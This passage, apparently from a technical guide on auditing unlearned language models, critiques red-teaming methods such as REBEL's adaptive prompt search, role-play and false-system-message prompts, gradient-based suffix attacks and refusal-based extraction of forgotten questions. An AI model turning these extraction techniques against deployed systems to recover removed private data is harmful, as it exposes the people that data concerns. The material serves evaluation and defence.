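The last substitute is a blind guesser, another language model that gets only the probe and instructions to give its best guess. This works for private records and invented people, but not for published facts, which the guesser may know. A stronger model may guess better than the audited one, and subtracting its score could hide leaks, so the auditor should try several guessers and report the range. For single facts, the guesses also show which part of an answer the probe gives away.

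## Searching for prompts that bring the answer back

An auditor with a fixed list of probes can't follow up on a partial answer. In adaptive search, a program scores each reply and uses the scores to choose the next prompts, so it can find leaks that a fixed list misses. But because it makes thousands of attempts and stops at the first success, it is far more likely than a single question to get a correct answer by lucky guess.

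### How REBEL works

*REBEL* (Rybak, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) describes a search of this kind. It is unrelated to REBEL-large, the fact extractor in HANKER. The program links the audited model to a generator and a judge, both of which are Qwen2.5 7B. For each forgotten question, the search runs as follows.

1. The program sends the plain question to the audited model. The judge compares the reply with the correct answer and gives a leakage score and a verdict, leaked or not leaked. If the reply leaked, the search ends.
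2. Otherwise the generator writes 1,500 variants of the question. It receives the question, the correct answer, the prompt to improve and that prompt's score, with an instruction not to put the answer in the new prompt.
3. The program sends the variants to the model, and the judge scores the replies. The search ends at the first leak.
4. If nothing leaked, the program keeps the 20 highest-scoring prompts, and the generator writes 80 new versions of each.
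5. Three smaller rounds follow in the same way: 50 versions of each of the best 12 prompts, then 40 of each of the best 8, then 40 of each of the best 5.

A question that never leaks therefore uses

$$1500 + 20\cdot 80 + 12\cdot 50 + 8\cdot 40 + 5\cdot 40 = 4220$$

prompts. The generator's instructions depend on the score. Below 0.3, it should drop the approach and try something different, such as a fictional story. Between 0.3 and 0.8, it should keep the idea and rephrase it, and above 0.8 it should change only details. Partial credit matters here because it shows which failed prompts are worth developing.

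Rybak and colleagues tested small Llama models on the 400 questions of TOFU's 10% task. They compared the search with asking the plain question and with drawing 1,000 random replies to one fixed prompt. Attack success rate is the percentage of questions for which at least one reply leaked. IdkDPO and IdkNLL are two forms of "I don't know" training.

| Method | Plain question | 1,000 samples | REBEL |
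|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 2.0 | 45.25 | 60.0 |
| NPO | 4.75 | 18.75 | 36.25 |
| AltPO | 1.5 | 13.25 | 30.0 |
| IdkDPO | 0 | 4.75 | 22.0 |
| IdkNLL | 0.5 | 3.25 | 22.0 |
| RMU | 0.25 | 1.75 | 16.5 |
| GradDiff | 0 | 1.75 | 8.25 |

Rybak and colleagues conclude that these methods hide knowledge without removing it, and that adaptive search exposes it. The figures could also have other causes, which an auditor needs to rule out.

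### More prompts, and more varied ones

REBEL's search had up to 4,220 attempts per question, and the sampling baseline had 1,000. The baseline was still rising when it stopped. For SimNPO, it rose from 34.5% at 100 samples to 45.25% at 1,000. If it gained another 10.75 points with each tenfold increase in samples, it would reach about 52% at 4,220, and REBEL's lead would shrink from 15 points to 8. The same rough calculation gives 6% against REBEL's 22% for IdkDPO, and 2.5% against 8.25% for GradDiff. So the unequal budgets may explain about half of REBEL's lead on SimNPO but little of it on the other methods.

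Besides having a larger budget, the search tries thousands of different prompts while the baseline repeats one, so the comparison doesn't show whether adapting to the scores helped. All 1,500 variants in the first round come from the plain question, before the search has learned anything from replies to its own prompts. In trials with other schedules, Rybak and colleagues found that most leaks appeared in the early rounds. They also show that the number of high-scoring prompts grows from round to round, but they describe it as a cumulative total, which can't fall even if the search learns nothing.

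There is no comparison with 4,220 different prompts that the generator writes from the plain question alone. If these recovered 20% of the IdkDPO answers, an auditor could ask more varied questions instead of running the later rounds.

### Answers carried in the prompt

The generator sees the correct answer and doesn't always follow the instruction to leave it out. Rybak and colleagues print a trace from a SimNPO model about Hina Ameen, an invented author who grew up in Karachi and writes about geology. In the first round, the generator asked how her upbringing in Karachi might have shaped her geological stories. In the second, it told the model to imagine being Ameen and reflect on a childhood in Karachi. The model described the city's coast, mountains and deserts. The judge scored this reply 0.95 and recorded a leak, although a model with no information about Ameen could have written the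 same thing.

The trace contains a second mistake. The model answered the plain question of where Ameen grew up with "Karachi, Pakistan", but the judge scored that reply only 0.20 and did not count it. Rybak and colleagues present the trace as evidence that the search can recover from a judge's error, though the model had revealed the city before the search began. If the judge often missed such replies, the figures in the first column of the table are too low and the search looks more effective than it was.

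A program can reject prompts that contain "Karachi". Subtler hints are harder to catch. Three other successes that Rybak and colleagues print contain no complete answer, but they differ in how much they prove:

- Behrouz Rohani's genre is Star Wars. The plain question asked for his genre and drew a refusal. The successful prompt asked what "universe" his "literary magic" enchants, a word that the generator probably chose because it knew the answer. Still, Star Wars is a very specific guess, so the model may have remembered it.
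- Rajeev Majumdar's novels have a South Asian setting. The successful prompt asked for the setting of a fictional world inspired by his books, and the model chose a South Asian country. His name makes that an easy guess.
- Nikolai Abilov identifies as LGBTQ+. The successful prompt left out his surname and asked how "Nikolai" explores his identity and the challenges in his community. The model's reply about the LGBTQ+ community may owe nothing to what it learned about Abilov.

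The paper doesn't report how many successful prompts contained part of the answer, so readers can't correct the 60% for SimNPO from the published figures. To avoid this objection, a success must have a prompt that adds no information to the original question and a reply that contains something hard to guess, such as the title of an invented novel.

Withholding the answer from the generator would help but not solve the problem. Suppose the generator tries several cities and the model repeats each one. Only the prompt with "Karachi" gets a high score, so the score reveals the answer, and the next round will build on that prompt. The auditor still has to filter out prompts that contain the answer.

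### Lucky guesses and judge errors

Rybak and colleagues ran no search on a retrained reference, although TOFU makes one easy to train. This control matters more for a search than for a fixed list of questions. Suppose a model that never saw the data would give the right answer once in every 1,000 varied prompts. If the replies were independent, the chance of at least one correct guess in 4,220 attempts would be

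$$1 - 0.999^{4220} \approx 0.985$$

With 1,000 attempts, it would be 63%. Real replies are not independent, but a search this long will probably produce the right answer by chance if the fact has few plausible answers, such as an author's gender.

Judge errors accumulate in the same way. A judge that wrongly reports a leak once in 10,000 replies would do so at least once for about 34% of the questions that used all 4,220 prompts. The search also makes such errors more likely, because it develops whatever the judge scores highly. Rybak and colleagues checked some of the judge's decisions by hand and found no false alarms among the highest scores. They argue that judge errors mostly make the success rate too low. But their paper includes a false alarm on a question about Moshe Ben-David's upcoming books. The reference answer is that no public information exists about them, but the model invented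 a title and the judge counted it as a leak. That error raised the scores of the plain question and the repeated samples, while the search failed on the question.

Lucky guesses could still be common despite GradDiff's low rate, because a damaged model may guess less often than a fluent one. In the printed example, the GradDiff model answered the plain question with a string of quotation marks. Measuring how many of SimNPO's 240 recovered answers the search would have found anyway requires running the same search on a fluent model trained without the forget set.

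### Four-option questions

Rybak and colleagues also ran the search on 100 of WMDP's biology questions, with six unlearned versions of Llama 3 8B. The plain questions gave success rates between 21% and 32%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The search raised them to between 31% and 93%. This part of the study required the probabilities of the four answer letters, so an auditor who sees only replies could not repeat it.

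A search succeeds here as soon as the correct letter becomes the most probable one. A model without the knowledge that picked a letter at random for each rewrite would be right at least once in ten attempts 94% of the time. Another such model might answer B whatever the wording, and it would be right on only about 25% of questions. The success rate from guessing could therefore be almost anywhere between 25% and 100%, and it can only be measured by running the search on a model without the knowledge.

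The generator also had more help than on TOFU. It received the probability of every option, along with instructions to argue against the strongest wrong option or add keywords that fit the correct one. In two of the three printed examples, the rewrite changes the question's meaning, but the original letter still counts as the recovered answer. The 93% may therefore partly measure how easily the generator can steer the model towards a given letter.

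The low results are more informative, because the design favours the attacker. Thousands of rewrites raised SimNPO only from 22% to 33% and GradDiff from 21% to 31%. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) reports similar resistance to other black-box attacks on biology questions. One unlearned Llama 3 model scored 27% on the plain questions and 25% under two black-box attacks, but 62% when the attacker used its weights. An ELM version of Zephyr was an exception. A black-box attack spread over several turns of conversation raised its accuracy from 27% to 54%, compared with 49% for the attack that used its weights.

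### Whether standard scores predict recoverability

Rybak and colleagues claim that neither standard forgetting scores nor relearning speed reliably ranks unlearning methods by how much a search can recover. Relearning speed is how quickly a model regains the knowledge when trained on a little of the forgotten data. They base this claim on a comparison of NPO and SimNPO. On WMDP, the two had similar accuracy (27% and 25%) and similar relearning curves, but the search succeeded on 60% of questions for NPO and 33% for SimNPO. On TOFU, the order reversed, with 36.25% for NPO and 60% for SimNPO.

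This shows that methods with similar scores can differ under search, but one pair can't show that the scores fail to rank methods in general. The paper's other figures point the other way for WMDP:

| Method | Accuracy on plain questions | Success rate of the search |
|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 25 | 33 |
| GradDiff | 27 | 31 |
| NPO | 27 | 60 |
| IdkDPO | 33 | 69 |
| IdkNLL | 34 | 93 |
| UNDIAL (trains the model on its own predictions, with the forgotten answer made less likely) | 35 | 85 |

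The two columns rank the methods in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of about 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement. Some agreement is inevitable because a correct answer to the plain question already counts as a success. But the plain-question success rates on the 100 questions differ by only 11 points, while the results of the search differ by 62.

On TOFU, five unlearning methods have both standard scores and search results. Ranking them by word overlap with the reference answers gives almost the same order as the search, with only NPO and SimNPO swapped, but ranking them by token probability matches the search less closely. IdkNLL left the correct answers with an average probability of 0.55, the highest of the five, but the search recovered only 22% of them, tied for the lowest. An auditor with access to token probabilities would have had evidence of knowledge that the search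 mostly failed to extract, even with 4,220 prompts per question.

As for relearning, Rybak and colleagues print curves for only NPO and SimNPO, which is too few to test a ranking.

### A repaired design

An auditor can keep the search and remove most of these doubts with four changes.

1. The generator gets the question and the scores but not the answer. A program then rejects every prompt that contains a word or synonym from the answer, unless the original question contained it too.
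2. Repeated samples, varied prompts without feedback and adaptive prompts each get the same number of attempts per question. The differences show what variety and feedback each contribute.
3. The auditor runs the full search separately on the retrained reference, with the same budget. Sending it only the successful prompts is not enough, because the unlearned model had thousands of chances to guess correctly and the reference would have only one. If the search succeeds on 60% of the questions for the unlearned model and 25% for the reference, the excess is 35 points.
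4. The auditor sends each successful prompt to the unlearned model again, perhaps ten times, and has a person or a second judge from another developer read the replies. A remembered fact should come back more often than a lucky guess.

For multiple-choice questions, the generator should also vary only the text around the question. Otherwise the model may be answering a different question.

### Eight kinds of attack on 40 questions

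Gupta and colleagues adapted REBEL to compare kinds of attack. They trained Llama 3.2 3B on the TOFU authors, applied four unlearning methods to remove two of them, and attacked each resulting model with eight kinds of prompt for each of the 40 questions about those two authors. Llama 3.1 8B wrote the prompts and rewrote those that failed. The judge was a second copy of that model, fine-tuned on TOFU. The table gives the percentage of replies with a leakage score above 0.2.

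| Kind of prompt | NPO | SimNPO | AltPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 75.0 | 80.0 | 77.5 | 87.5 |
| Appeal to authority, such as academic research | 82.5 | 82.5 | 90.0 | 87.5 |
| False system message | 87.5 | 85.0 | 90.0 | 87.5 |
| Direct | 77.5 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 82.5 |
| Hypothetical | 80.0 | 77.5 | 85.0 | 82.5 |
| Multiple choice | 47.5 | 50.0 | 45.0 | 70.0 |
| Completion | 72.5 | 77.5 | 75.0 | 95.0 |
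| Structured reasoning | 60.0 | 65.0 | 60.0 | 82.5 |
| Average | 72.8 | 74.7 | 75.3 | 84.3 |

The averages are close to the 87.5% that Gupta and colleagues report for the "unprotected base model". By contrast, the same four models scored between 0.765 and 0.999 on TOFU's forget quality, where 1 is best. Gupta and colleagues conclude that models which pass the standard test still output the information when attacked.

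The "direct" prompts suggest another explanation. The printed example tells the model to answer from its training data, repeats TOFU's question and asks for the full factual answer. Such a prompt is barely an attack, yet this kind succeeded 77.5% to 82.5% of the time. For three of the four methods, it did better than the average of all eight kinds. The false system message, the strongest attack on three of the models, beat it by only 5 to 10 points, or two to four questions out of 40.

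So most of the contrast may come from the change of measure. Forget quality measures closeness to a retrained reference, while attack success rate counts replies without a reference. Measuring what the attacks added would require the same judge's scores for the plain questions, which Gupta and colleagues do not report. If the plain questions also scored around 80%, the attacks added almost nothing.

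The threshold of 0.2 raises the rates further. Rybak and colleagues' judge treated replies that it scored around 0.8 as not leaked, so their 60% for SimNPO and the 74.7% here are not comparable. Gupta and colleagues had one person check ten replies, and the judge's decision matched that person's on seven. One of the three errors shows that the judge probably rewards similar wording even when the facts are wrong. Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti's parents are a florist and a game developer, but the SimNPO model said that they were an architect and a journalist. The judge scored this reply 0.739. It contains 11 of the reference answer's 14 words in the same order, and only the occupations are missing. Gupta and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.924 between the judge's scores and word overlap as support for the judge, but a judge that rewarded wording instead of facts would show the same correlation.

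In another error, an RMU model said that Nikolai Abilov writes about computer programming. His genre is African American literature, but the reply scored 0.213 and counted as a leak. In the third error, a SimNPO model correctly stated that Abilov identifies as LGBTQ+, but the reply scored 0.190, just below the threshold. Ten replies are too few to estimate an error rate, and they were not a random sample. Even if they had been, seven matches out of ten would be consistent with a true agreement rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

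A retrained reference might also score highly with this judge, since it would invent answers in the style of the biographies. A SimNPO model with a forget quality of 0.999 and an attack success rate of 74.7% could be behaving almost exactly like such a reference. The 87.5% for the "base language model" can't replace a test of a retrained reference, partly because its meaning is unclear. Gupta and colleagues use that term elsewhere for Llama before it learned about the authors. If the 87.5% belongs to that model, the judge reports leaks from a model that never saw the data. The figure more likely belongs to the model after it learned about them, in which case it is roughly the highest rate one could expect.

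Some of the leaks are certainly real. After a false system message, the NPO model reproduced word for word a long sentence about how Abilov's style was shaped by his father's artistic skills and his mother's sociological expertise. The prompt contained none of that detail, and a model that had never seen the sentence could not have guessed it. The study therefore establishes that the model retained some of the answers it was meant to forget, but not that it retained three quarters of them.

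The comparison between attack types is even weaker, because the rewriting changed the prompts. One printed "multiple choice" prompt, for example, contains a request for a neutral summary of possible answers instead of a list of options.

### Zero leakage in three languages

Gupta and colleagues also translated the 40 questions into seven languages and sent them to the four models without any attack. Of the 1,116 replies, 33 (2.95%) leaked. The rate was 10% in German, 5% in Spanish, 2.5% to 5% in French and 2.5% in Chinese. It was zero for every model in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese.

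They counted a leak when the reply's ROUGE-L score exceeded 0.3. They translated the questions back into English to check their quality, but do not mention translating the replies. If they compared the replies with the English reference answers, a correct answer in Arabic script would share almost no words with the reference and score near zero, while a German or Spanish reply would share the names and a few similar words. The results fit this explanation, since the languages written in the Latin alphabet had the highest rates. The Chinese leaks, one question in 40 for each model, could be replies given in English.

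The zeros are therefore not evidence that the models had forgotten the answers in those languages. An auditor could translate the replies into English before scoring them, or use a judge that reads the language. The auditor could also test the scoring by sending the translated questions to the original model, before any unlearning. If that model also scored zero in Arabic, either the scoring failed or the model could never answer in Arabic.

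### Searching for a suffix

A program can leave a question unchanged and search for a string of tokens to put after it. The string often looks like nonsense. Most such searches build on greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a method for defeating refusals. The program starts with random tokens and uses the model's gradients to calculate which replacements would make a chosen reply more probable. It then tests some of them, keeps the best and repeats. Calculating the gradients requires the model's weights.

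To and Le (2025), in *Harry Potter is Still Here!*, use this method in a tool called LURK. They search for suffixes that make the unlearned model more likely to begin its reply with a phrase such as "Let's meet a famous wizard! Harry Potter is". A language model then checks whether the rest of the reply includes any name or term unique to the series that was not in the question. This rule would have excluded a repetition of "Karachi" from the question, but an auditor should also exclude terms that appear in the suffix.

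On Llama 3.1 8B, the share of prompts that drew such a reference fell from 54.6% to 45.8% after task-vector unlearning and rose to 84.9% with the suffixes. That is well above the original model's rate, which suggests that the suffixes both undid the unlearning and made the model talk about Harry Potter more than usual. To and Le did not try suffixes on the original model, so the size of this second effect is unknown. OPT-2.7B, a weaker model, gives a rough idea of the false-alarm rate because it produced no references even before unlearning. With suffixes, one unlearned version of it stayed at zero and another reached 5.2%. Llama 3.1 8B's 84.9% is far above this range, but the 4.0% and 8.4% for two unlearned versions of Llama 2 7B are not.

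The Dynamic Unlearning Attack of Yuan, Jin and colleagues, in *Towards Robust Knowledge Unlearning*, searches for one suffix that works on many questions. They tested it on ten Llama 3 8B models, each trained with NPO to unlearn a different target. Suffixes found using the weights from before unlearning worked nearly as well as suffixes found using the unlearned model's weights. An auditor who has the original weights can therefore use them to find suffixes for testing an unlearned model that returns only text.

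Yuan and colleagues say they recovered the knowledge in 55.2% of questions. However, their figure plots average word overlap with the correct answers, which was already around 40% without a suffix, and the largest gain they report is 15.25 points. The 55.2% is probably the average overlap under attack, not a share of questions.

### When the forget set is unknown

All of these searches start from a known question, but an outside auditor may not know what the developer removed. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (Au, Kurmanji and colleagues, 2026) shows that refusals can reveal it. The paper's method, Targeted Active Search, needs only the text of the replies and a collection of questions that the model should still answer.

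1. A program collects the names in the retained questions and turns the questions into templates, such as "Where was [name] born?" For TOFU, Au and colleagues used a language model to reduce 3,606 templates to 74, then kept 30 that have short, definite answers.
2. The program fills templates with names, sends them to the model and scores how closely each reply resembles a refusal.
3. For each name it keeps a Beta distribution, which describes how strongly the replies so far suggest that the developer removed something about that person. The distribution starts flat, with $\alpha = \beta = 1$, and its mean is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. With one name per question, a refusal adds 4 to $\alpha$ by default and an ordinary answer adds 1 to $\beta$. One refusal therefore raises the mean from 0.5 to 0.83.
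4. At each step, the program draws a random value from every name's distribution and asks about the name with the highest draw. Suspicious names come up often, and names with little evidence still get a chance. The program chooses templates in a similar way and learns to avoid those that draw refusals about everyone.
5. In a final check, the leading names get equal numbers of questions. The program then puts the chosen name into every template and keeps the questions that the model refuses.

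When the developer had removed facts about one author, the search identified that author in every run on TOFU. On average, it reconstructed 87% of the forgotten questions. A language model judged the matches and counted two questions as the same if they shared a topic. Only 58% of the questions the search produced were in the forget set, because the models also refused other questions about the same person.

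Au and colleagues report that the search needed up to 99.7% fewer queries than trying all 804,138 combinations of 3,606 templates and 223 names. The 30 selected templates give only 6,690 combinations. The full budget of 5,000 queries would cover three quarters of these, and the version that stops early used 2,488 queries, or 37%. Most of the saving therefore comes from merging and discarding templates. Choosing queries adaptively still helps, since random queries with the same budget identified the author in only 18.5% of runs.

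The method works only if the model refuses to answer and the forgotten person appears in the retained questions. All three unlearning methods in the study produced refusals, but AltPO trains a model to give plausible false answers, which this search would treat as ordinary replies. Au and colleagues met the second condition by removing only some of the facts about an author. In the standard TOFU task, the developer removes every question about the chosen authors, so Carmen Montenegro's name would not be among the candidates unless the auditor added it from another source.

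The search recovers questions without their answers, so the auditor still needs a source for the answers before testing whether the model leaks them. When the questions are about a private person, a question alone may do harm. If a hospital's model answers ordinary questions about a patient but refuses when someone asks about HIV treatment, the refusal suggests what the patient wanted to hide. Tests that look only for leaked answers miss this. On PISTOL, a benchmark about relations between pairs of entities, the outputs of models unlearned with NPO had no word overlap with the forgotten answers, but the search reconstructed 96% of the forgotten questions.

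## Measuring how varied the probes are and what they cover

A search that builds on its successful probes can produce many that are nearly the same. REBEL starts each round from the previous round's highest-scoring prompts, so if a request to imagine being the author scores well, most of the next round may be requests of that kind. The auditor therefore has to check how much the probes differ from one another and, separately, how many of the listed facts they test.

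### Why a successful prompt crowds out the others

In *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in red teaming, the practice of attacking a model to find its faults. They used reinforcement learning to train GPT-2, a small language model, to write prompts that draw toxic replies from a target model. This kind of training makes a generator more likely to repeat whatever was rewarded. Once it has found a few prompts that work, it can keep collecting rewards by repeating them, and it receives no extra reward for finding new ones.

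A common way to get more varied prompts is to raise the generator's temperature setting, which makes its choice of words more random. This helped Hong and colleagues, but they still got far fewer kinds of prompts than they wanted. Keeping the generator closer to the original GPT-2 also increased variety, but made the prompts less effective. Neither change rewards the generator for producing prompts that differ from its earlier ones.

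Three other approaches do, but researchers designed them for general safety testing, so their success rates don't show how well they would recover unlearned facts.

### A grid with one prompt in each cell

Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, sort prompts into a grid. In their main experiment it had ten risk categories, such as fraud, and ten attack styles, such as role-play or misspelling, which made 100 cells. The program repeats four steps:

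1. It picks a prompt from the grid at random and chooses a different cell to improve, favouring cells with weak prompts.
2. A language model rewrites the prompt to fit the category and style of the chosen cell.
3. The program discards the new prompt if its wording is too close to the old one.
4. The target model answers. A judge compares the reply with the reply to the prompt already in the cell, and the program keeps the prompt that drew the more unsafe one.

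After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the prompts in the grid drew unsafe replies from Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, and 98% did so from Mistral and Vicuna models.

Removing the third step raised the success rate from 92% to 99%, but it also raised the average overlap in wording between prompts from 0.42 to 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1. The program had put the same effective prompts in many cells. It could do this because it labels each prompt with the cell it was written for and does not check that the prompt fits.

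In an unlearning audit, the rows of the grid could be facts and the columns question types. A second language model should then check that each probe matches its label. For example, a probe labelled "Montenegro's genre, reversed question" should test that fact with a reversed question.

Samvelyan and colleagues also searched for trivia questions that a Llama 2 model answers wrongly, using a grid that sorted the questions by topic, question word and length. When the program rewrote earlier questions, it filled 97% of the cells, compared with 90% when it wrote every question from scratch. The rewritten questions also overlapped less in wording (0.50 against 0.60). Building on earlier successes can therefore increase variety if each rewrite has to fill a different cell.

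With only one prompt per cell, the auditor can't tell whether a fact leaks in response to one wording or dozens. *RainbowPlus* (2025) instead keeps every prompt that scores above a threshold.

### Rewards for novelty

Hong and colleagues add bonuses to the generator's reward when a new prompt $x$ differs from the set $\mathcal{X}$ of all its earlier prompts:

$$B_{\text{wording}}(x) = -\sum_{n=1}^{K} \text{SelfBLEU}_{\mathcal{X}}(x,n) \qquad B_{\text{meaning}}(x) = -\sum_{x' \in \mathcal{X}} \cos\big(\phi(x), \phi(x')\big)$$

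The first bonus falls when $x$ shares sequences of $n$ words with earlier prompts, and the second falls when $x$ resembles them in meaning. The *embedding model* $\phi$ turns a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. A third bonus rewards randomness.

With these bonuses, the generator wrote more varied prompts than other trained generators and drew at least as many toxic replies. The bonus for randomness alone did not reduce overlap in wording. A rival method that rewarded variety in the target's replies produced less varied prompts, so an auditor shouldn't assume from varied replies that the probes were equally varied.

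The method found 196 prompts that drew toxic replies from a Llama 2 chat model, which had given none on a curated test. But the paper's examples raise doubts about the classifier used to count them. It gave a 94% probability of toxicity to a reply explaining that a language model can't become a doctor, and 51% to one claiming that college football is not a real activity, though both replies are strange but hardly toxic. A search that rewards novelty will also find new classifier errors, and in an unlearning audit each one could look like another leaked fact.

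*TriPlay-RL* (2026) uses the same two measures of similarity but compares new prompts only with earlier successful ones. This discourages the generator from repeating successful attacks but not failed ones, which also use up queries.

### Required changes from one probe to the next

Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *CART*, do not train the generator. Their program chooses a risk category by random draws from Beta distributions, much as Au and colleagues' program chose names. A language model called the Challenger then writes a probe. It must change something from earlier probes, such as the persona, subject area, language or format, and record what it changed. It receives short descriptions of only the 12 most recent probes and the five that exposed the most serious failures, so an older template can return unnoticed.

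CART also assigns each probe to a cell in a matrix of 12 risks and 9 abilities. One run of 99 probes first tested each risk once, then sent 58 of the remaining 87 probes to the two weakest risk categories. Those two rows contain only 18 cells, and the 39 probes in the other rows could fill at most 39 more. The run therefore tested at most 57 of the 108 cells. Concentrating on known weaknesses may find more failures, but it leaves gaps in coverage, which the matrix shows.

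CART found more failures than stored benchmark prompts did in every target model where the two were compared. Zhang and colleagues tested the model Kimi K2.6 with seven Challengers and seven judges. Failure rates ranged from 0% to 5.5% with the stored prompts and from 8.1% to 77% with CART. Most of the variation in CART's rates came from the Challenger. The average rate was 57.8% with GPT-5.5 and 12.7% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, so an audit that relies on one generator may miss many failures. Zhang and colleagues did not measure the effect of the required changes separately, so CART's advantage may come mainly from its choice of risks or from the Challenger.

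### A search for the opposite fault in unlearned models

In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) used novelty rewards on unlearned models, but to find harmless knowledge that unlearning had destroyed. They trained a Llama 2 model to write questions and rewarded it when the unlearned model gave a poor answer, with the highest reward for gibberish. They also gave bonuses for new wording and new meaning, following Hong and colleagues' design.

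They report that 98.7% of the resulting questions drew answers of the lowest quality, although the original model could answer them. But they had kept only questions that earned the highest reward, so a figure close to 100% was almost inevitable. It shows that they could find such questions but doesn't measure how common they are. A second set gives a better idea of the damage around the forgotten subject. For that set, a language model wrote harmless questions from keywords in the forget set, without feedback from the unlearned model, and 75.2% of them drew answers of the lowest quality.

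An auditor looking for residual knowledge could replace the reward for poor answers with the leakage score. The novelty bonus would also have to change, because a generator rewarded for new wording can keep rephrasing a question about a fact that has already leaked. A bonus for testing a new combination of fact and question type would avoid this.

### What each measure leaves out

No single number describes both the variety of the probes and their coverage.

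| Measure | What it reports | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Fact coverage | Share of the listed facts that at least one probe tests | Facts missing from the list, and untried ways of asking |
| Cell coverage | Share of the combinations of fact and question type that at least one probe tests | Question types outside the grid, and variety within a cell |
| Self-BLEU | Average overlap in word sequences between each probe and the others, from 0 to 1 | Whether differently worded probes ask the same thing |
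| Embedding distance | Average difference in meaning between probes, according to an embedding model | Small changes that alter the answer, such as a different date |
| Vendi score | The effective number of different probes, according to a measure of similarity | Which facts the probes test |
| Discovery curve | Number of distinct leaking facts found, against probes spent | Leaks that none of these probes can draw out |

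The first two measures need a list of facts, and the second also needs a list of question types. Jiang and colleagues generated about 4.1 questions per fact on HANKER's list but did not sort the questions by type, so their figures show fact coverage but not cell coverage.

A set of probes can vary widely in wording yet cover few facts. Suppose an auditor lists 20 facts from Carmen Montenegro's biography and chooses five question types, which makes 100 cells, one per pairing. A language model then writes 1,000 paraphrases of one question about her genre, in the style of text messages, quiz questions and letters to a librarian. The paraphrases share few phrases, so their self-BLEU is low, but they cover only one fact and one cell. A second set of 100 probes, written from templates, could fill every cell but have a high self-BLEU because the templates repeat phrases. An auditor who chose the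 set with the lower self-BLEU would test only Montenegro's genre.

Self-BLEU also tends to rise with the number of probes, because each probe has more others to overlap with. Comparisons are therefore fair only between sets of the same size.

The Vendi score, which Ko and colleagues use to measure the variety of their questions, starts with a table of the similarities between all pairs of $n$ probes, where each probe has a similarity of 1 with itself. After dividing the table by $n$, the auditor calculates its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, which add up to 1, and then

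$$V = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big)$$

Ten identical probes have a score of 1, and ten completely unrelated ones have a score of 10. If nine are identical and the tenth is unrelated, the score is about 1.4.

A Vendi score depends heavily on the embedding model. The 1,000 genre probes all test one fact, but their score is about 2.8 if the model assigns every pair a similarity of 0.9, and about 63 if it assigns every pair 0.5. Vendi scores can help compare two sets of probes under the same embedding model, but they can't replace a count of the facts tested.

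Repetition also makes results look more certain than they are. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, compares questions by the sequences of characters they share. In one set of 200, it found 38 redundant questions, all from the same source. Treating all 200 as independent makes a confidence interval too narrow by a factor of $\sqrt{200/162} \approx 1.11$. This method misses differently worded questions about the same fact, so an unlearning audit should also group its results by fact before calculating uncertainty.

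### Reading the discovery curve

The discovery curve usually rises quickly at first and then flattens. A flat curve may mean that few leaks remain, or that the generator has stopped producing new kinds of questions. The auditor can check by switching to another generator or question type. If the curve rises again, the earlier probes missed some leaks.

The order of the probes also affects the shape of the curve. If the auditor tests the best-known facts first, it may flatten simply because the later facts are more obscure. For a fixed set of probes, the auditor can shuffle the results many times and plot the average curve.

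Unlike a discovery curve, the running failure rate that Zhang and colleagues plot doesn't show whether later failures are new. In one series of CART runs, the average failure rate was 57.73% after 225 probes and 57.83% after 285, which they take as evidence that the estimate had settled. But a running rate inevitably moves more slowly as results accumulate. Between 270 and 285 probes, it could have changed by only about three percentage points, even if all 15 new probes had given the same result. Over the same probes, a discovery curve would climb steadily if each failure exposed a different weakness and stay flat if they all repeated earlier ones.

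### Estimating the leaks that two generators missed

*Capture-recapture* is a method from ecology for estimating the size of an animal population from two samples. An auditor can use it to estimate how many leaking facts two generators both missed, as in the earlier comparison of two specialists' lists.

Suppose two generators work independently on the same list of facts. The first finds 60 leaking facts and the second 50, with 30 in common (the figures are invented). The second generator has found half of the first one's leaks, so by the same reasoning the total is about 100:

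$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{60 \times 50}{30} = 100$$

Together the generators have found $60 + 50 - 30 = 80$ facts, so about 20 remain to be found. With so few facts in common, chance alone could move the estimate by about 15 in either direction. The method used here is the Petersen estimate, one of three population estimates that *Mark-Evaluate* (2020) adapts to assess generated text.

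The estimate will be too low if the generators tend to miss the same facts. Suppose that 50 facts leak easily and each generator finds 80% of them, while another 50 are harder and each finds only 20%. Each generator will find about 50 facts, with 34 in common, and the formula will give about 74 instead of 100. If neither generator can find the harder facts, the estimate will leave them out. Even generators from different developers may share such gaps. If neither ever puts a paragraph of Hindi before a question, the estimate will omit facts that leak only with that prompt.

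Other problems make the estimate too high. A generator that mostly writes paraphrases may have few leaks in common with one that mostly writes reversed questions, even when the two together have found nearly everything. Judge errors have a similar effect because the two lists are unlikely to contain the same false leaks. If ten facts on each list are errors that the other generator did not repeat, removing them lowers the counts from 60 and 50 to 50 and 40. The lists still have 30 facts in common, so the estimate falls from 100 to 67. The auditor should therefore first check the facts that only one generator found.

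### Estimates from facts that leaked once or twice

The auditor can also estimate how many leaks the audit missed by counting how often each fact leaked. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an auditor sends randomly chosen probes and gets 70 leaking replies, which reveal 40 different facts. Of these facts, 20 leaked once, 12 leaked twice, 6 leaked three times and 2 leaked four times. That so many leaked only once suggests that the audit missed others by chance.

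The *Good–Turing estimate* makes this precise. The chance that the next leaking reply will reveal a new fact is roughly the number of facts seen once, divided by the number of leaking replies:

$$\frac{n_1}{n} = \frac{20}{70} \approx 29\%$$

To estimate the total number of leaking facts, the auditor can use a formula that Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, apply to short pieces of prompts that improve a model's performance. They collect these pieces in three ways: by searching online, asking a language model, and extracting them from prompts that another program has optimised. If $S$ is the number of different items found, $f_1$ the number found once and $f_2$ the number found twice, the estimated total is

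$$\hat N = S + \frac{f_1(f_1-1)}{2(f_2+1)}$$

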